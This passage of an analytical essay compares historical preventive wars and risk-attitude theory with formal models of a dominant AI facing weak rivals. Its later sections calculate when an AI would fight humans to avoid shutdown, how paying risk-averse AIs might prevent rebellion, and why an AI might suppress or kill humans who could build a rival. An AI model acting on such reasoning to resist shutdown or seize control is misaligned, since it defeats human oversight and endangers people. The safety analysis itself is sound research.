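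O'Neill also has a more basic objection. To call someone risk-averse is to say that they prefer a sure outcome to a gamble with the same average, and calculating that average requires a scale such as dollars. Even then, the answer can depend on the scale. Suppose an investor puts $10,000 away for ten years, with an even chance of earning 10 or 20 percent a year for the whole period. With preferences that O'Neill uses as an example, the investor finds this gamble as good as a sure 15.4 percent. The average rate is only 15 percent, so she seems to like risk. But she is risk-averse when the outcomes are measured in money, because the gamble pays either $25,937 or $61,917, an average of $43,927, and a sure 15.4 percent would pay only about $41,900.

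War and peace have no natural scale of this kind. One theory of war placed defeat, peace and victory at equal distances and inferred leaders' attitudes to risk from that spacing. O'Neill shows that merely dividing "defeat" into three grades could change a leader's classification from risk-averse to risk-seeking.

He thinks comparisons between people are still meaningful. If two leaders face the same choice, and one takes the sure outcome while the other gambles, the gambler cannot be the more risk-averse. But leaders in history have rarely faced the same choice. President Bush and the Israeli government both considered bombing the same Syrian reactor in 2007 and only Israel did, but Israel borders Syria and had more to lose. Cato and Scipio Nasica sat in the same Senate, but they disagreed about whether Carthage's survival was bad for Rome, which is a different question from how much risk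 to accept.

It is also often unclear which option was the gamble. Lyndon Johnson's advisers had to choose between accepting a Chinese bomb and risking a wider war in Asia. A risk-averse adviser could have recommended either course, depending on which danger he thought was worse.

### The cases side by side

Comparing the cases can at least show whether the actors that struck faced different circumstances from those that held back. But the estimates being compared are uncertain, as Iraq in 2003 illustrates. In the London Review of Books in 2008, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron guessed that officials who sincerely thought Iraq might have banned weapons would have put the chance at one in three or one in five. George Tenet's phrase "slam dunk" implies a much higher figure.

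The table gives the chance, loss and cost as leaders seem to have seen them at the time. An asterisk marks a guess.

| Case | Response | Chance of the danger | Loss feared | Expected cost of acting | Information | Rival growing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome and Carthage, 149 BC | Struck | Low in the near future* | Another long war* | Low* | Good on wealth, poor on intentions* | In wealth |
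| Stalin's mass operations, 1937–38 | Struck | About 5% per victim* | His power, especially in wartime* | Low for Stalin* | Very poor | Stalin thought so* |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Struck | High* | Nuclear attack | Low* | Good on the reactor, poor on plans | Yes |
| United States and Iraq, 2003 | Struck | 20–33%* or much higher | Terrorists with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Low* | Poor | Washington thought so |
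| Israel, United States and Iran, 2025 | Struck | High* | Nuclear attack* | Moderate* | Good on uranium, poor on plans | Yes |
| Rome and its client kingdoms | Mostly held back | Low* | Small, except near Parthia* | Moderate: garrisons and revolts* | Good* | Mostly not* |
| Britain, France and Germany, 1936 | Held back | Uncertain | Another great war* | High | Fair on arms, poor on aims* | Yes |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Held back | Bomb near certain, war uncertain* | Nuclear war* | Very high | Poor* | Yes |
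| United States and China, 1964 | Held back | Bomb near certain, attack unlikely | Nuclear attack* | High: a wider war | Fair, but wrong about the bomb's fuel | Yes |
| United States and Cuba after the missile crisis | Did not invade | Low* | Small* | High* | Good* | Not by the 1990s |

The two groups differ most clearly in how much they expected to lose by acting. The actors that struck probably expected to lose little, although Rome and the United States were wrong about that. Most of those that held back expected a major war or a difficult occupation. But the evidence for this column is weak, because a leader who has already decided on war has a reason to play down the likely losses, and one who has decided against it has a reason to exaggerate them.

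The likelihood of the danger does not distinguish those who struck from those who held back. The United States let two hostile states get nuclear weapons when it was nearly certain that they would, and invaded Iraq on much weaker evidence. Nor does the loss they feared, because leaders in both groups worried about nuclear attack.

Three of the rivals that stronger states left alone were growing, so growth was not enough to bring an attack. But all the actors that struck seem to have believed that the danger was increasing, while Cuba and most client kingdoms were not getting stronger. The belief that a rival is growing may therefore be close to necessary for a preventive attack.

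Some governments in both groups had poor information. A government that attacks because it cannot estimate the danger may have what O'Neill and others call ambiguity aversion, a dislike of choices whose odds are unclear. Several experiments O'Neill cites found no correlation between ambiguity aversion and risk aversion, so a leader could be happy to gamble at known odds but unable to tolerate a secretive neighbour.

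The cases in the table can be explained without risk aversion. A risk-neutral government would also attack when it expected small losses and hold back when it expected large ones. The American cases count against a fixed national attitude to risk, since the United States struck in some and held back in others, although under different leaders.

### Paying extra for zero

Some well-documented habits of mind can look like risk aversion but work differently. One is the certainty effect, the extra value people place on removing a risk completely.

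The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky demonstrated it in 1979 with hypothetical choices. Of 95 people, 80 percent preferred a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80 percent chance of 4,000. When the researchers divided both chances by four, 65 percent preferred a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000.

Risk aversion can explain the first result but not the reversal. Let u(x) be the value someone places on winning x, with u(0) = 0. Choosing a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000 means that u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000), so the same person should also prefer a 25% chance of 3,000 to a 20% chance of 4,000. When neither option was certain, however, the majority chose the chance of 4,000.

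Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987), in *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks*, looked for the same effect in a setting closer to controlling a small threat. They surveyed more than 1,500 shoppers in Greensboro, North Carolina, about an invented insecticide or toilet bowl cleaner. Interviewers told shoppers without young children that every 10,000 bottles of the insecticide, which cost $10 each, caused 15 inhalation poisonings and 15 skin poisonings, and asked how much more they would pay for a safer product. The table shows the average extra payment for each successive cut in risk.

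| Cut in both risks, per 10,000 bottles | Extra payment per bottle |
|---|---|
| From 15 to 10 | $1.04 |
| From 10 to 5 | $0.34 |
| From 5 to 0 | $2.41 |

All three cuts prevent the same number of poisonings. A risk-averse buyer should therefore pay about the same for each, or slightly less for the later ones because she has already spent some money. The shoppers behaved as expected for the second cut but paid seven times as much for the third. 65 percent of them valued the third cut more than the second, and 6 percent valued it less.

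Viscusi and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate small risks, or give them too much weight even when they know the odds. But they also offer a sensible reason for paying extra to eliminate a risk completely, which is that people can then stop worrying about it. Powell similarly argues that a state may fight to avoid having to stay on guard.

If rulers think like these shoppers, a dominant power might tolerate a moderate danger but go to great lengths to remove the last of it. Rome's demand that the Carthaginians abandon their city after they had given up their weapons would fit this pattern, though greed could also explain it. The certainty effect can favour a strike only if the ruler believes it will eliminate the danger. Stalin's police could not have found every enemy, and bombing Iran left the uranium unaccounted for, so those actions could provide at most a feeling of safety.

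The effect also can't fully explain the one percent doctrine. In a formula that Kahneman and Tversky fitted to later experiments, a 1 percent chance of a loss gets about as much weight as a 4 percent chance should, which is a substantial exaggeration but far from the certainty the doctrine assumes.

The shoppers reacted even more strongly to an increase in risk. Interviewers asked what discount would persuade them to accept one extra poisoning of each kind per 10,000 bottles, and 77 percent of those asked about the insecticide above said they would not buy it at any price. Yet they were already using products they had just heard were dangerous. This may help explain why rulers live with old threats but react sharply to growing ones. But the evidence is only a survey about household chemicals, and none of the shoppers had to pay.

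### Gambling to avoid a loss

Kahneman and Tversky also asked people to choose between losing 3,000 pounds for certain and an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000. The average loss from the gamble is 3,200 pounds, which is worse than the sure loss, but 92 percent chose it. Most people had avoided the gamble when they stood to gain.

Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues repeated the 1979 study with 4,098 people in 19 countries (*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, 2020). They reproduced the results for 94 percent of the questions, though the effects were somewhat weaker.

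In prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky built on such results, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses hurt more than equal gains please (loss aversion). Under the theory, each further loss also hurts less than the one before, which makes a gamble attractive to someone who already expects to lose.

A leader who takes his country's present strength as the reference point will see decline as a sure loss. He may see war as a gamble that could prevent that loss, and take it even if its average outcome is worse than decline. Moltke's "the sooner the better" fits this description. On this account, a leader who starts a preventive war is seeking risk, whereas the usual explanation is that he is averse to it.

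A dominant power that isn't declining has no such reason to gamble. A war would risk what it already has, and loss aversion would make its leaders value that more than anything they might win. They would tend to leave weak rivals alone. The theory could also explain some of the restraint in the 1930s and 1940s, since British leaders hoped to catch up with Germany and American officials hoped to outgrow the Soviet Union. Leaders who expected their position to improve with time would not have seen waiting as a sure loss.

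The theory can explain almost any decision if the historian chooses the reference point afterwards. The United States lost its nuclear monopoly in 1949 but did not go to war over it. O'Neill adds that scholars tend to look for risk-taking in decisions that failed. They might study Kennedy's failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 but ignore his successful blockade the next year, which was also a gamble. Nobody can calculate the average outcome of a war as they can for an 80 percent chance of 4,000 pounds, so it is hard to show that any particular war was a worse bet than peace.

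### Blame for the attack that got through

An official may also strike at a small threat to protect his own career. Suppose missing an attack would do 100 units of damage to his career, ordering a needless raid would do 0.5, and a raid always removes the threat. He does best for himself by ordering a raid whenever the chance of an attack is above about 0.5 percent, though the right threshold for his country might be 10 percent. He doesn't need to be risk-averse to choose the lower threshold, because his losses differ from the public's.

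*A policy maker's dilemma* (McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther, 2011) examines how people assign this kind of blame. In principle, the public seems to want officials to consider probabilities. In a pilot study of 60 students, 55 percent wanted the Department of Homeland Security to balance the likelihood of attacks against their consequences, and almost nobody wanted it to set its budget to avoid blame.

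The researchers then recruited members of the Decision Analysis Society, whose profession is to weigh outcomes by their probability. For each of 14 possible terrorist attacks, some analysts rated how much they would blame the government for failing to prevent it, and others rated how likely it was. All of them then rated how much priority each attack should get in the budget. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match, the average correlation between an analyst's budget priorities and other ratings was 0.63 for blame but only 0.23 for likelihood.

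In another experiment, 180 adults judged 12 possible attacks, and some of them also saw a ranking of how likely the attacks were. Those who saw the ranking gave more of the budget to likelier attacks, but seeing it made no detectable difference to how much they would blame the government. Low odds are therefore unlikely to spare an official much blame if he ignores a threat and the attack happens.

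These results do not show that officials act out of fear of blame. People blamed the government most for the attacks that would do the most harm, and that harm may also be why they gave those attacks priority. When McGraw and colleagues adjusted for severity in a third study, the remaining link between blame and budgets was not statistically significant. They also asked only about attacks that the government failed to prevent, not about officials who attacked harmless people. The experiments therefore support the claim that officials answer for misses, but not that they seldom answer for false positives.

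The other half is plausible, because the victims of a false positive are often foreigners or prisoners who cannot vote. American voters re-elected Bush in 2004, after inspectors had failed to find the weapons he went to war over. But blame can also restrain a leader. Johnson would have found an unprovoked attack on China hard to explain to voters in 1964. Blame explains the actions of Stalin's policemen better than it explains his own. They could be shot for missing an enemy, but by 1937 nobody could hold Stalin responsible for anything.

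### The cases that nobody wrote down

Historians write about Carthage and the Terror because they were extreme. Routine toleration leaves few records, since officials don't have to explain in writing why the United States did not attack Costa Rica this year. Suppose strong states had 1,000 weak rivals, attacked 50 and ignored 950. If historians wrote about 40 of the attacks and 10 of the peaceful cases, strong states would have attacked in 80 percent of the recorded cases but only 5 percent of all cases.

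The examples of restraint are unusual too. China's bomb is well documented because Kennedy seriously considered destroying it, and the restraint toward Germany is famous because it ended in disaster. Even a count that includes rejected attacks, like Fuhrmann and Kreps's, leaves out the rivals that nobody considered attacking.

The choice of cases can also distort the comparison between the two groups. The attacks on Stalin's victims and Iraq are well known partly because the targets posed so little danger, while the restraint towards Germany and the Soviet Union is well known because they posed so much. A list of such cases will make the level of danger look irrelevant, even if states are more likely to attack the rivals they fear most, as Fuhrmann and Kreps found with nuclear programmes. The difference in how much the two groups expected to lose by striking is less open to this distortion,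 because expected losses had little to do with why these cases became famous, but it still rests on ten cases and many guesses.

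## How would a dominant AI's attitude to risk and time change what it does about small threats?

Historians have to guess a ruler's attitude to risk from what he did. With a hypothetical AI, we can instead assume an attitude and work out how the AI would treat a weak rival. The calculations below leave out a great deal, but they show which attitudes lead to zero tolerance.

### What is it worth to end a small recurring risk?

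Suppose that a dominant AI gains 1 in every period, and that each period brings a chance h of losing everything for good. Its discount factor is γ. The AI gains 1 now, and with probability 1 − h it reaches the next period and faces the same prospect again. The value of its future, V, is therefore 1 + γ(1 − h)V, which gives:

V = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − h))

Without the risk, V is 1 / (1 − γ). The difference between V with and without the risk is the most that a risk-neutral AI would give up to remove the risk permanently. The table shows this difference for a risk of 0.1 percent per period.

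| Discount factor | Future without the risk | Future with the risk | Value of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 90.99 | 9.01 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 500.25 | 499.75 |

The danger is the same in every row, but the least patient AI would give up less than a tenth of one period's gain to eliminate it, while the most patient would give up half the value of its future. A 0.1 percent risk per period is negligible over ten periods, but an AI that faces it for 1,000 periods has only about a 37 percent chance of surviving.

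Patience also makes the last part of a risk the most valuable part to remove. At a discount factor of 0.999, cutting the risk from 0.1 to 0.05 percent is worth about 167, and cutting it from 0.05 percent to zero is worth about 333. At a discount factor of 0.9, the two cuts are worth almost the same. The shoppers in the insecticide survey also paid most for the final cut, which seemed to be a quirk of human psychology. For a very patient AI, the same preference would follow from arithmetic, because only complete removal gives it an unlimited future.

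These values are much smaller if the AI also faces dangers it can't remove. With a further 1 percent risk in every period, ending the 0.1 percent risk is worth about 7.5 at a discount factor of 0.999, instead of 500. The values are also much smaller if the rival is falling behind. If the AI's own growth halves the risk each period, ending the risk immediately is worth only about 0.2 at a discount factor of 0.99, instead of 9.

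Like the states in Powell's model of arms spending, the AI can compare attacking a rival with staying on guard. If watching the rival keeps it harmless and costs 0.01 per period, then at a discount factor of 0.99 the total discounted cost of watching forever is 1. An attack makes sense only if it costs less than that.

Patience can also be a reason to wait. Suppose an attack would lower the AI's utility by 5 and the discount factor is 0.99. Waiting one period makes the AI worse off by only about 0.04, because the extra risk is small and the loss of 5 comes later. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if there is even a 1 percent chance that the AI will discover it doesn't need to attack. A patient AI that faces a small, steady risk has plenty of time to investigate, but one that faces a growing rival does not, because each delay makes the attack harder.

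All of this depends on how long a period is. A 0.1 percent risk per year is small, but a 0.1 percent risk per day adds up to about 31 percent in a year.

### An AI that humans can still switch off

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, uses the same structure to ask when an AI under human control would fight to escape it. In this preprint, the AI earns a fixed reward at each step, and humans shut it down with probability p at each step. At any time it can confront them, which ends the risk permanently. Confrontation costs C, and the AI earns nothing during that step. Measured in steps of reward, it pays if C is below:

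C* = γ / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 percent risk of shutdown, C* is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75, so the AI would give up nearly 49 steps of reward to remove the risk. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 percent risk, it would give up only about 3.7 steps. With a discount factor of 0.5, it would not fight even if the risk were 50 percent and fighting took only one step of reward, because it values that step more than the later reward that fighting would protect.

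Saklakov concludes in a preprint that a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, will almost inevitably have an incentive to remove human control. An impatient AI is an exception in Saklakov's own model. Saklakov also argues that if the AI would lose nothing by fighting, humans who know this will try to shut it down first, so peace is unstable. This is the logic of preemptive war, and it applies only while humans can still shut the AI down.

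The most important limitation is the assumption that confrontation always succeeds. Suppose instead that a failed attempt would end the AI, and that a successful one would only lose it a step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 percent risk of shutdown at each step, the AI would fight if its chance of success were above about 51 percent. The threshold is this low because the risk of shutdown has already halved the value of the AI's future. If the risk were only 0.1 percent, the AI would need a chance of about 92 percent. An AI that is already fairly secure has more to lose, so it should demand much better odds before fighting.

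The AI in the preprint is also risk-neutral, and it is not yet dominant. Changing either of these assumptions can change what it does.

### How much more does a risk-averse AI pay?

One way to model risk aversion is to assume that each extra unit of wealth adds less utility than the one before, where utility measures how much an outcome is worth to the agent. Suppose an AI's utility is the square root of its wealth. It has 100 units of wealth, which gives it a utility of 10, and a 1 percent chance of losing everything. Its expected utility is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, the same as it would get from a sure 98.01. It would therefore pay up to 1.99 to remove the risk, while a risk-neutral AI would pay at most 1.

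Doubling the price is a small effect compared with moving the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99, which multiplied the value of removing a risk by about 100.

With logarithmic utility, the effect is unlimited. The logarithm of a number falls without limit as the number approaches zero, so total ruin is infinitely bad. An AI with this utility would have zero tolerance for the risk of ruin, because it would accept any certain loss that left it with something in order to eliminate even a tiny chance of losing everything.

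How much the AI would give up to remove the 1 percent risk depends entirely on how much ruin would leave it. If disaster would leave the AI with 1 out of its 100, it would give up only about 4.5. If disaster would leave it with 0.0001, it would give up about 12.9. An AI that kept even a tiny hidden reserve would therefore not have zero tolerance. If every option left some chance of total ruin, the calculation would give no reason to prefer any of them. Defending the one percent doctrine by appeal to an infinite loss has the same flaw.

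### When the attack could itself be fatal

So far, we have assumed that removing the threat brings a known loss and no risk. But real attacks can backfire. A cornered rival might use a weapon it had kept in reserve, or the AI's own subordinate systems might turn against it.

If leaving a rival alone and attacking it both risk total ruin, an AI should choose the option with the smaller chance of ruin, whatever its attitude to risk, provided the two are otherwise equal. Being risk-averse therefore gives it no special reason to attack.

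A risk-averse AI can be less willing to attack than a risk-neutral one if the rival is too weak to ruin it. Suppose that the AI has 100 units and the rival has a 20 percent chance of taking 10 of them. An attack would remove the rival but would have a 1.5 percent chance of destroying the AI. A risk-neutral AI attacks, because its expected loss is 1.5 from attacking and 2 from tolerating the rival. An AI with square-root utility leaves the rival alone, because its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9.487 = 9.897 from tolerating the rival and 0.985 × 10 = 9.85 from attacking.

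The AI with logarithmic utility is an extreme case of this. It would accept almost any certain loss to remove a one in a million chance of total ruin, so it would not run that same risk to get rid of a rival that could take at most 10.

### Reducing a risk and ending it

Many measures against a threat only make it less likely. A more risk-averse actor does not always spend more on such measures.

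In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-insurance, such as a bunker, which makes a loss smaller if it happens, from self-protection, such as an arrest, which makes the loss less likely. In 1985 Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed that a more risk-averse person always spends more on self-insurance but may spend less on self-protection. If the disaster happens anyway, the money spent on self-protection is lost too, which makes the worst outcome worse.

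Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources and a disaster would leave it with 5. The table compares how much a risk-neutral AI and one with logarithmic utility would give up for each of four measures.

| Measure | Risk-neutral AI pays up to | Logarithmic AI pays up to |
|---|---|---|
| End a 10% risk | 9.50 | 25.9 |
| Cut a 10% risk to 5% | 4.75 | 4.41 |
| End a 1% risk | 0.95 | 2.95 |
| Cut a 1% risk to 0.5% | 0.48 | 1.34 |

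In the second row, the more risk-averse AI spends less than the risk-neutral AI, because if it spent 4.75 and the disaster came anyway, it would have only 0.25 left. It still spends nearly three times as much as the risk-neutral AI to end the 10 percent risk, because it would then never face the disaster. It also spends more than the risk-neutral AI on both measures against the 1 percent risk, since neither would use up much of the 5 that a disaster would leave.

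Dionne and Eeckhoudt's result is therefore a weak reason to expect a risk-averse AI to tolerate small threats. It matters when a measure is expensive and leaves much of the danger in place, as Stalin's mass arrests would have done even if his fears had been justified. More encouragingly, their result also implies that a risk-averse AI has a strong reason to limit the damage a rival could do, for example by keeping backups and reserves in many places, which it can do without attacking anyone.

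### Reluctant to seize power, determined to keep it

Some researchers want to make AIs risk-averse. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes this as a second line of defence in case an AI turns out to be misaligned. Developers would pay the AI to cooperate. A risk-neutral AI that thought it had an even chance of taking over the universe would have to be offered more than half the universe, while a risk-averse AI would accept far less.

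The proposal is for constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. If w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments, its utility would be:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This utility can never rise above 1, and an AI with a few hundred dollars is already close to that limit. Suppose that a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success, that failure would leave the AI with nothing, and that the AI thinks there is a 51 percent chance that humans would pay it as promised. Forethought calculates that an offer of about $394 would make it cooperate. If the AI discounts future payments by 10 percent a year, that is equivalent to about 10 cents a day. Even an AI 10,000 times less risk-averse would cooperate for about $3.94 million.

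An AI with CARA also takes the same gambles whether it is rich or poor. This is an advantage over square-root and logarithmic utility, which make an AI more willing to gamble a given amount as it gets richer.

The same utility function has a different effect once the AI is powerful. If it already has $1 million and a rival has a 1 percent chance of taking all of it, its expected utility is 0.99, the same as it would get from a sure $461. It would therefore pay more than $999,500 to remove the risk. Because it has almost no use for more than a few hundred dollars, it would not gamble to get the universe, but it would give up nearly everything else to protect those few hundred dollars.

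This is why risk aversion may discourage an AI from seizing power but make it harsh in keeping it. Before an AI is dominant, rebelling is riskier than obeying. Once it is dominant, nobody can punish it for attacking a rival, and leaving the rival free may be the greater risk. Forethought accepts that an AI that is nearly certain of success would choose rebellion over payment, but hopes that weaker, less certain AIs can help to make later ones safe. However, a cautious AI might wait until it was strong enough to be nearly certain, in which case risk aversion would only postpone a takeover.

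CARA limits how good an outcome can be but not how bad, which creates a more extreme danger. Forethought gives the example of an AI that wants blue paperclips and dislikes red ones. It would turn down a near-certain chance of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. An AI that cared only about human welfare, and was risk-averse in this way, might try to drive humanity extinct to guard against a tiny chance of something worse. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining CARA with the unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

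They also reply to the fear that such an AI would take over to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20 percent. A successful rebellion would prevent it, but rebellion succeeds only half the time, so a 10 percent chance remains. If the AI cooperates instead, the chance stays at 20 percent, but the AI expects to be paid in 51 percent of those cases and can spend the money on making the catastrophe slightly less bad. That leaves a 9.8 percent chance of a catastrophe that the AI can't make less bad, which is just below the 10 percent chance under rebellion. An AI with CARA cares almost as much about making a catastrophe slightly less bad as about preventing it, so it cooperates.

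The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if payment is more likely than successful rebellion. A dominant AI is by definition very likely to win, so the argument would give it no reason to spare its remaining rivals.

Very high risk aversion can be bad for the weak even earlier. Forethought points out that an AI far more risk-averse than the proposed one would prefer a 99 percent chance of stealing $10 to a 51 percent chance of earning $394. Such an AI would avoid fighting a strong opponent but might still rob one that couldn't resist.

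### Four kinds of AI and one weak rival

The different AIs below are all in the same situation. Each gains 1 per period and cares about its total discounted gain. Before an AI is dominant, humans have a 1 percent chance of shutting it down in each period, and a weak rival adds a 0.1 percent chance that it will lose everything. Once it is dominant, only the 0.1 percent risk from the rival remains.

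The impatient AI has a discount factor of 0.9, and the other three have 0.99. The risk-averse AI has square-root utility, while the patient risk-neutral AI and the impatient one care only about the average outcome. The easily satisfied AI has a utility of 1 − e^(−w), so about 4.6 periods of gain give it 99 percent of its maximum possible utility.

The second column shows how likely success must be before the AI will risk its existence to take control from humans. The next two show the highest chance of destroying itself that it would accept to remove the weak rival permanently. The last shows how much it would give up to remove the rival without any danger. Here, unlike in Saklakov's model, an attack does not interrupt the AI's gains.

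| AI | Chance of success needed to seize control | Danger accepted before dominance | Danger accepted once dominant | Price paid for safe removal once dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and risk-averse | 69% | 2.6% | 5.6% | 10.8 out of 100 |
| Patient and risk-neutral | 53% | 4.7% | 9.0% | 9.0 out of 100 |
| Impatient | 92% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.09 out of 10 |
| Easily satisfied | 99.4% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 93 out of 100 |

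Before they are dominant, all four AIs would probably leave the weak rival alone, because an attack might alarm humans. None would attack the rival if doing so carried a 10 percent chance that humans would shut the attacker down. The patient AIs also have less to gain from an attack at this stage, because the rival is only a small part of the danger they face. The patient, risk-neutral AI is the most likely to attack humans, since it needs only slightly better than even odds of success.

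Dominance removes most of the danger of attacking. If the chance of disaster falls to 0.01 percent, all four AIs would accept it, and whether they attack depends on how much they must give up to do so. If that amount is 0.5, only the impatient AI leaves the rival alone. At 10, the patient and risk-neutral AI also holds back. At 50, only the easily satisfied AI still attacks.

The most surprising result is that the AI least willing to seize power would give up the most to keep it. But an AI so easily satisfied has little at stake. By leaving the rival alone, it would lose only about 0.06 percent of its possible utility, or about 0.2 millionths if it had a reserve worth 8 periods of gain that would survive any disaster. Even a slight reluctance to harm others would then be enough to stop it from attacking the rival. An AI like this is dangerous only if it has no other concerns, because it would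 then have nothing better to do with its surplus.

In the last column, the patient and risk-averse AI is only slightly harsher than the risk-neutral one, and it is more careful in the other columns. On these numbers, patience makes an AI far less tolerant of small threats than moderate risk aversion does, much as patience makes a declining state more willing to fight a preventive war.

Impatience protects the rival only if the AI loses something by attacking. An AI that ignored the harm to its victims might lose less than 0.09 by destroying a weak rival, and then even the impatient AI would do it. It might also attack for an immediate gain, such as the rival's computing power, which the table doesn't include.

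The table also leaves out any chance of a peaceful arrangement and holds the rival's strength constant. Its exact figures are not predictions. The contrast between the columns is more reliable because it follows from bounded utility. An AI that wants little has little reason to gamble for more or to hold on to its surplus.

### Can developers choose an AI's attitude to risk?

There is some evidence that training can influence present systems' attitude to risk. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, tried to give four language models the kind of risk aversion that Forethought recommends. They wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character and included the CARA formula. They gave the description to a copy of each model, which served as a teacher, and trained the model to respond as the teacher would without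 seeing the description.

After training, the two Gemma models nearly matched their teachers on choices between gambles, while the two Qwen models improved much less. When the researchers changed the form of the test, for example by replacing numerical odds with words such as "likely", the best Qwen versions chose correctly in 90 and 95 percent of cases. Models that had trained on the original form of the test did so in only 46 to 57 percent. The larger Gemma model had learned to be too cautious and turned down favourable gambles that an AI with the intended utility function would accept.

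The training unintentionally made all four models more likely to say that they preferred a smaller reward soon to a larger one later. If this also happened in a much more capable AI, training it to be risk-averse would make it less patient, and the table suggests that an impatient AI is the most tolerant of small threats. But answers to test questions about hypothetical rewards are weak evidence about how an AI would behave if it had real power, and developers cannot safely test this by giving it a real opportunity to take over.

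An AI's circumstances can also change how it treats risk, whatever its developers intended. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents Under Resource Constraints* studies agents that must stop once their resources run out, and finds that this can make them either risk-seeking or risk-averse. In a simple case, an agent that needs 1 unit per period to keep running, and has none left, will take a gamble with a 10 percent chance of winning 5, because it will stop otherwise. The same agent with 50 units would refuse to stake all of them on a gamble that was slightly favourable on average, if losing meant it had to stop.

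An AI that expects its developers to replace it next month has little to lose, while a dominant AI has a lot to lose. The same system might therefore take a desperate gamble to gain power and then become very cautious once it had it. Humans who watched it while it was weak would learn little about how it would treat them later.

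## Would a dominant AI behave like these powers?

Nobody has seen an AI with the power that those calculations assume, so the human cases are the closest thing to evidence about how one would behave. They are useful only where the reasons Rome, Stalin or the United States had to strike or hold back would also apply to an AI.

### How an AI would differ from a human ruler

Stalin's police killed harmless people partly because they were bad at telling them from enemies. An AI that could read most messages and watch most factories would make fewer such mistakes, although, as in the model of the purges, better information would also make suppression easier and so more tempting. Good surveillance would also let the AI wait, much as Debs and Monteiro's strong states can when a rival's arms programme is visible. If it could detect a dangerous project in its first week, it could leave everyone else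 alone. But surveillance would catch only threats that need visible preparation, such as building a large data centre, and would miss a plan that existed only in a few people's heads.

Human rulers depend on subordinates who may betray them. A dominant AI could use copies of itself instead, but whether that made it safer would depend on what it wanted. If it wanted as many paperclips as possible, its copies would want the same, and it would not matter which of them was in charge. But if it wanted to hold power itself, each copy would also want power for itself and could become a rival.

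Copies also share faults. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 subordinates, each with a 1 percent chance of turning against him, and he falls if at least 100 do. If their loyalties are unrelated, about 10 will turn, and the chance that 100 will is practically zero. If they are identical copies, there is a 99 percent chance none will turn and a 1 percent chance they all will. The average number of traitors is the same, but the ruler now has a 1 percent chance of falling. An AI could avoid this by making its subordinates different from one another, but it would then have to judge the loyalty of each.

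An AI's copies might also share a false belief about who is dangerous. Scipio Nasica opposed Cato's call to destroy Carthage, and in 1930 the Soviet supreme court objected to death sentences imposed without evidence. An AI that took advice only from its copies might hear no such objection, which would offset some of the benefit of better surveillance.

An AI doesn't have to die, so it doesn't have to fear an heir impatient to replace it. But small risks matter more over a long life. The most patient AI in the earlier example would give up half the value of its future to end a 0.1 percent risk per period. If each period is a year, an equally patient human ruler who also has a 3 percent annual chance of dying from natural causes would give up only about 3 percent of the value of his future.

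The contrast in lifespan is smaller for states, since Rome outlived every senator who voted to destroy Carthage. The AI's long life would also give its opponents more reason to risk a revolt, because they could not hope to outlive it as Soviet citizens could hope to outlive Stalin. An AI that rewrote itself might also end up with different goals, much as a new ruler might bring different goals to a state.

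Humans evolved to feel fear, and officials have political reasons to avoid blame. An AI might have neither motive, so it would not order a needless raid just to avoid blame. But the same feelings sometimes restrain rulers, as moral aversion and fear of the voters may have done in Washington, and an AI without fear or shame would lack those restraints. Even so, it might have learned to reason like a frightened or proud leader from the human writing in its training data.

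A dominant AI could use milder means than killing, such as disarming people, watching them, or limiting their access to the computing power that advanced AI requires. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments do something similar by tracking advanced AI chips, stopping smugglers from supplying them to terrorists, and requiring chips that can report their location. An AI could apply the same methods to everyone. If better algorithms let people build a dangerous system with fewer chips, the AI would have to tighten the controls, perhaps until they covered ordinary computers.

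### Could humans build a rival?

Humans might be much weaker than a dominant AI and still be a growing threat to it, because they could build another AI. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives this as his second reason for expecting an indifferent AI to kill everyone. His first is that the AI would want the Earth's energy and materials for other purposes.

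The argument about a rival needs these premises:

1. Humans who have built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than they are, could build another.
2. The new AI might be strong enough to threaten the old one.
3. The old AI has goals that it would serve less well if it lost power or had to share it.
4. Killing humans is easier than stopping them from building a rival, or than building defences against whatever they build.
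5. The AI does not care whether humans live.

Humans would need chips, electricity and time to build a rival, and a dominant AI could deny them all three. The new system would also start far behind. If the dominant AI kept improving, the danger might shrink every year, and removing a shrinking risk achieves much less than removing a steady one. The claim that a rival could become a threat is therefore most plausible soon after the first AI becomes dominant.

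If humans could build a dangerous rival, the AI would have a reason to stop them, but not necessarily to kill them. A promise not to build one would not be enough, because humans could not bind later generations to it, which is an example of the commitment problem. But the AI could enforce the ban itself. The case for killing depends entirely on the claims that killing is easier than control and that the AI is indifferent to humans.

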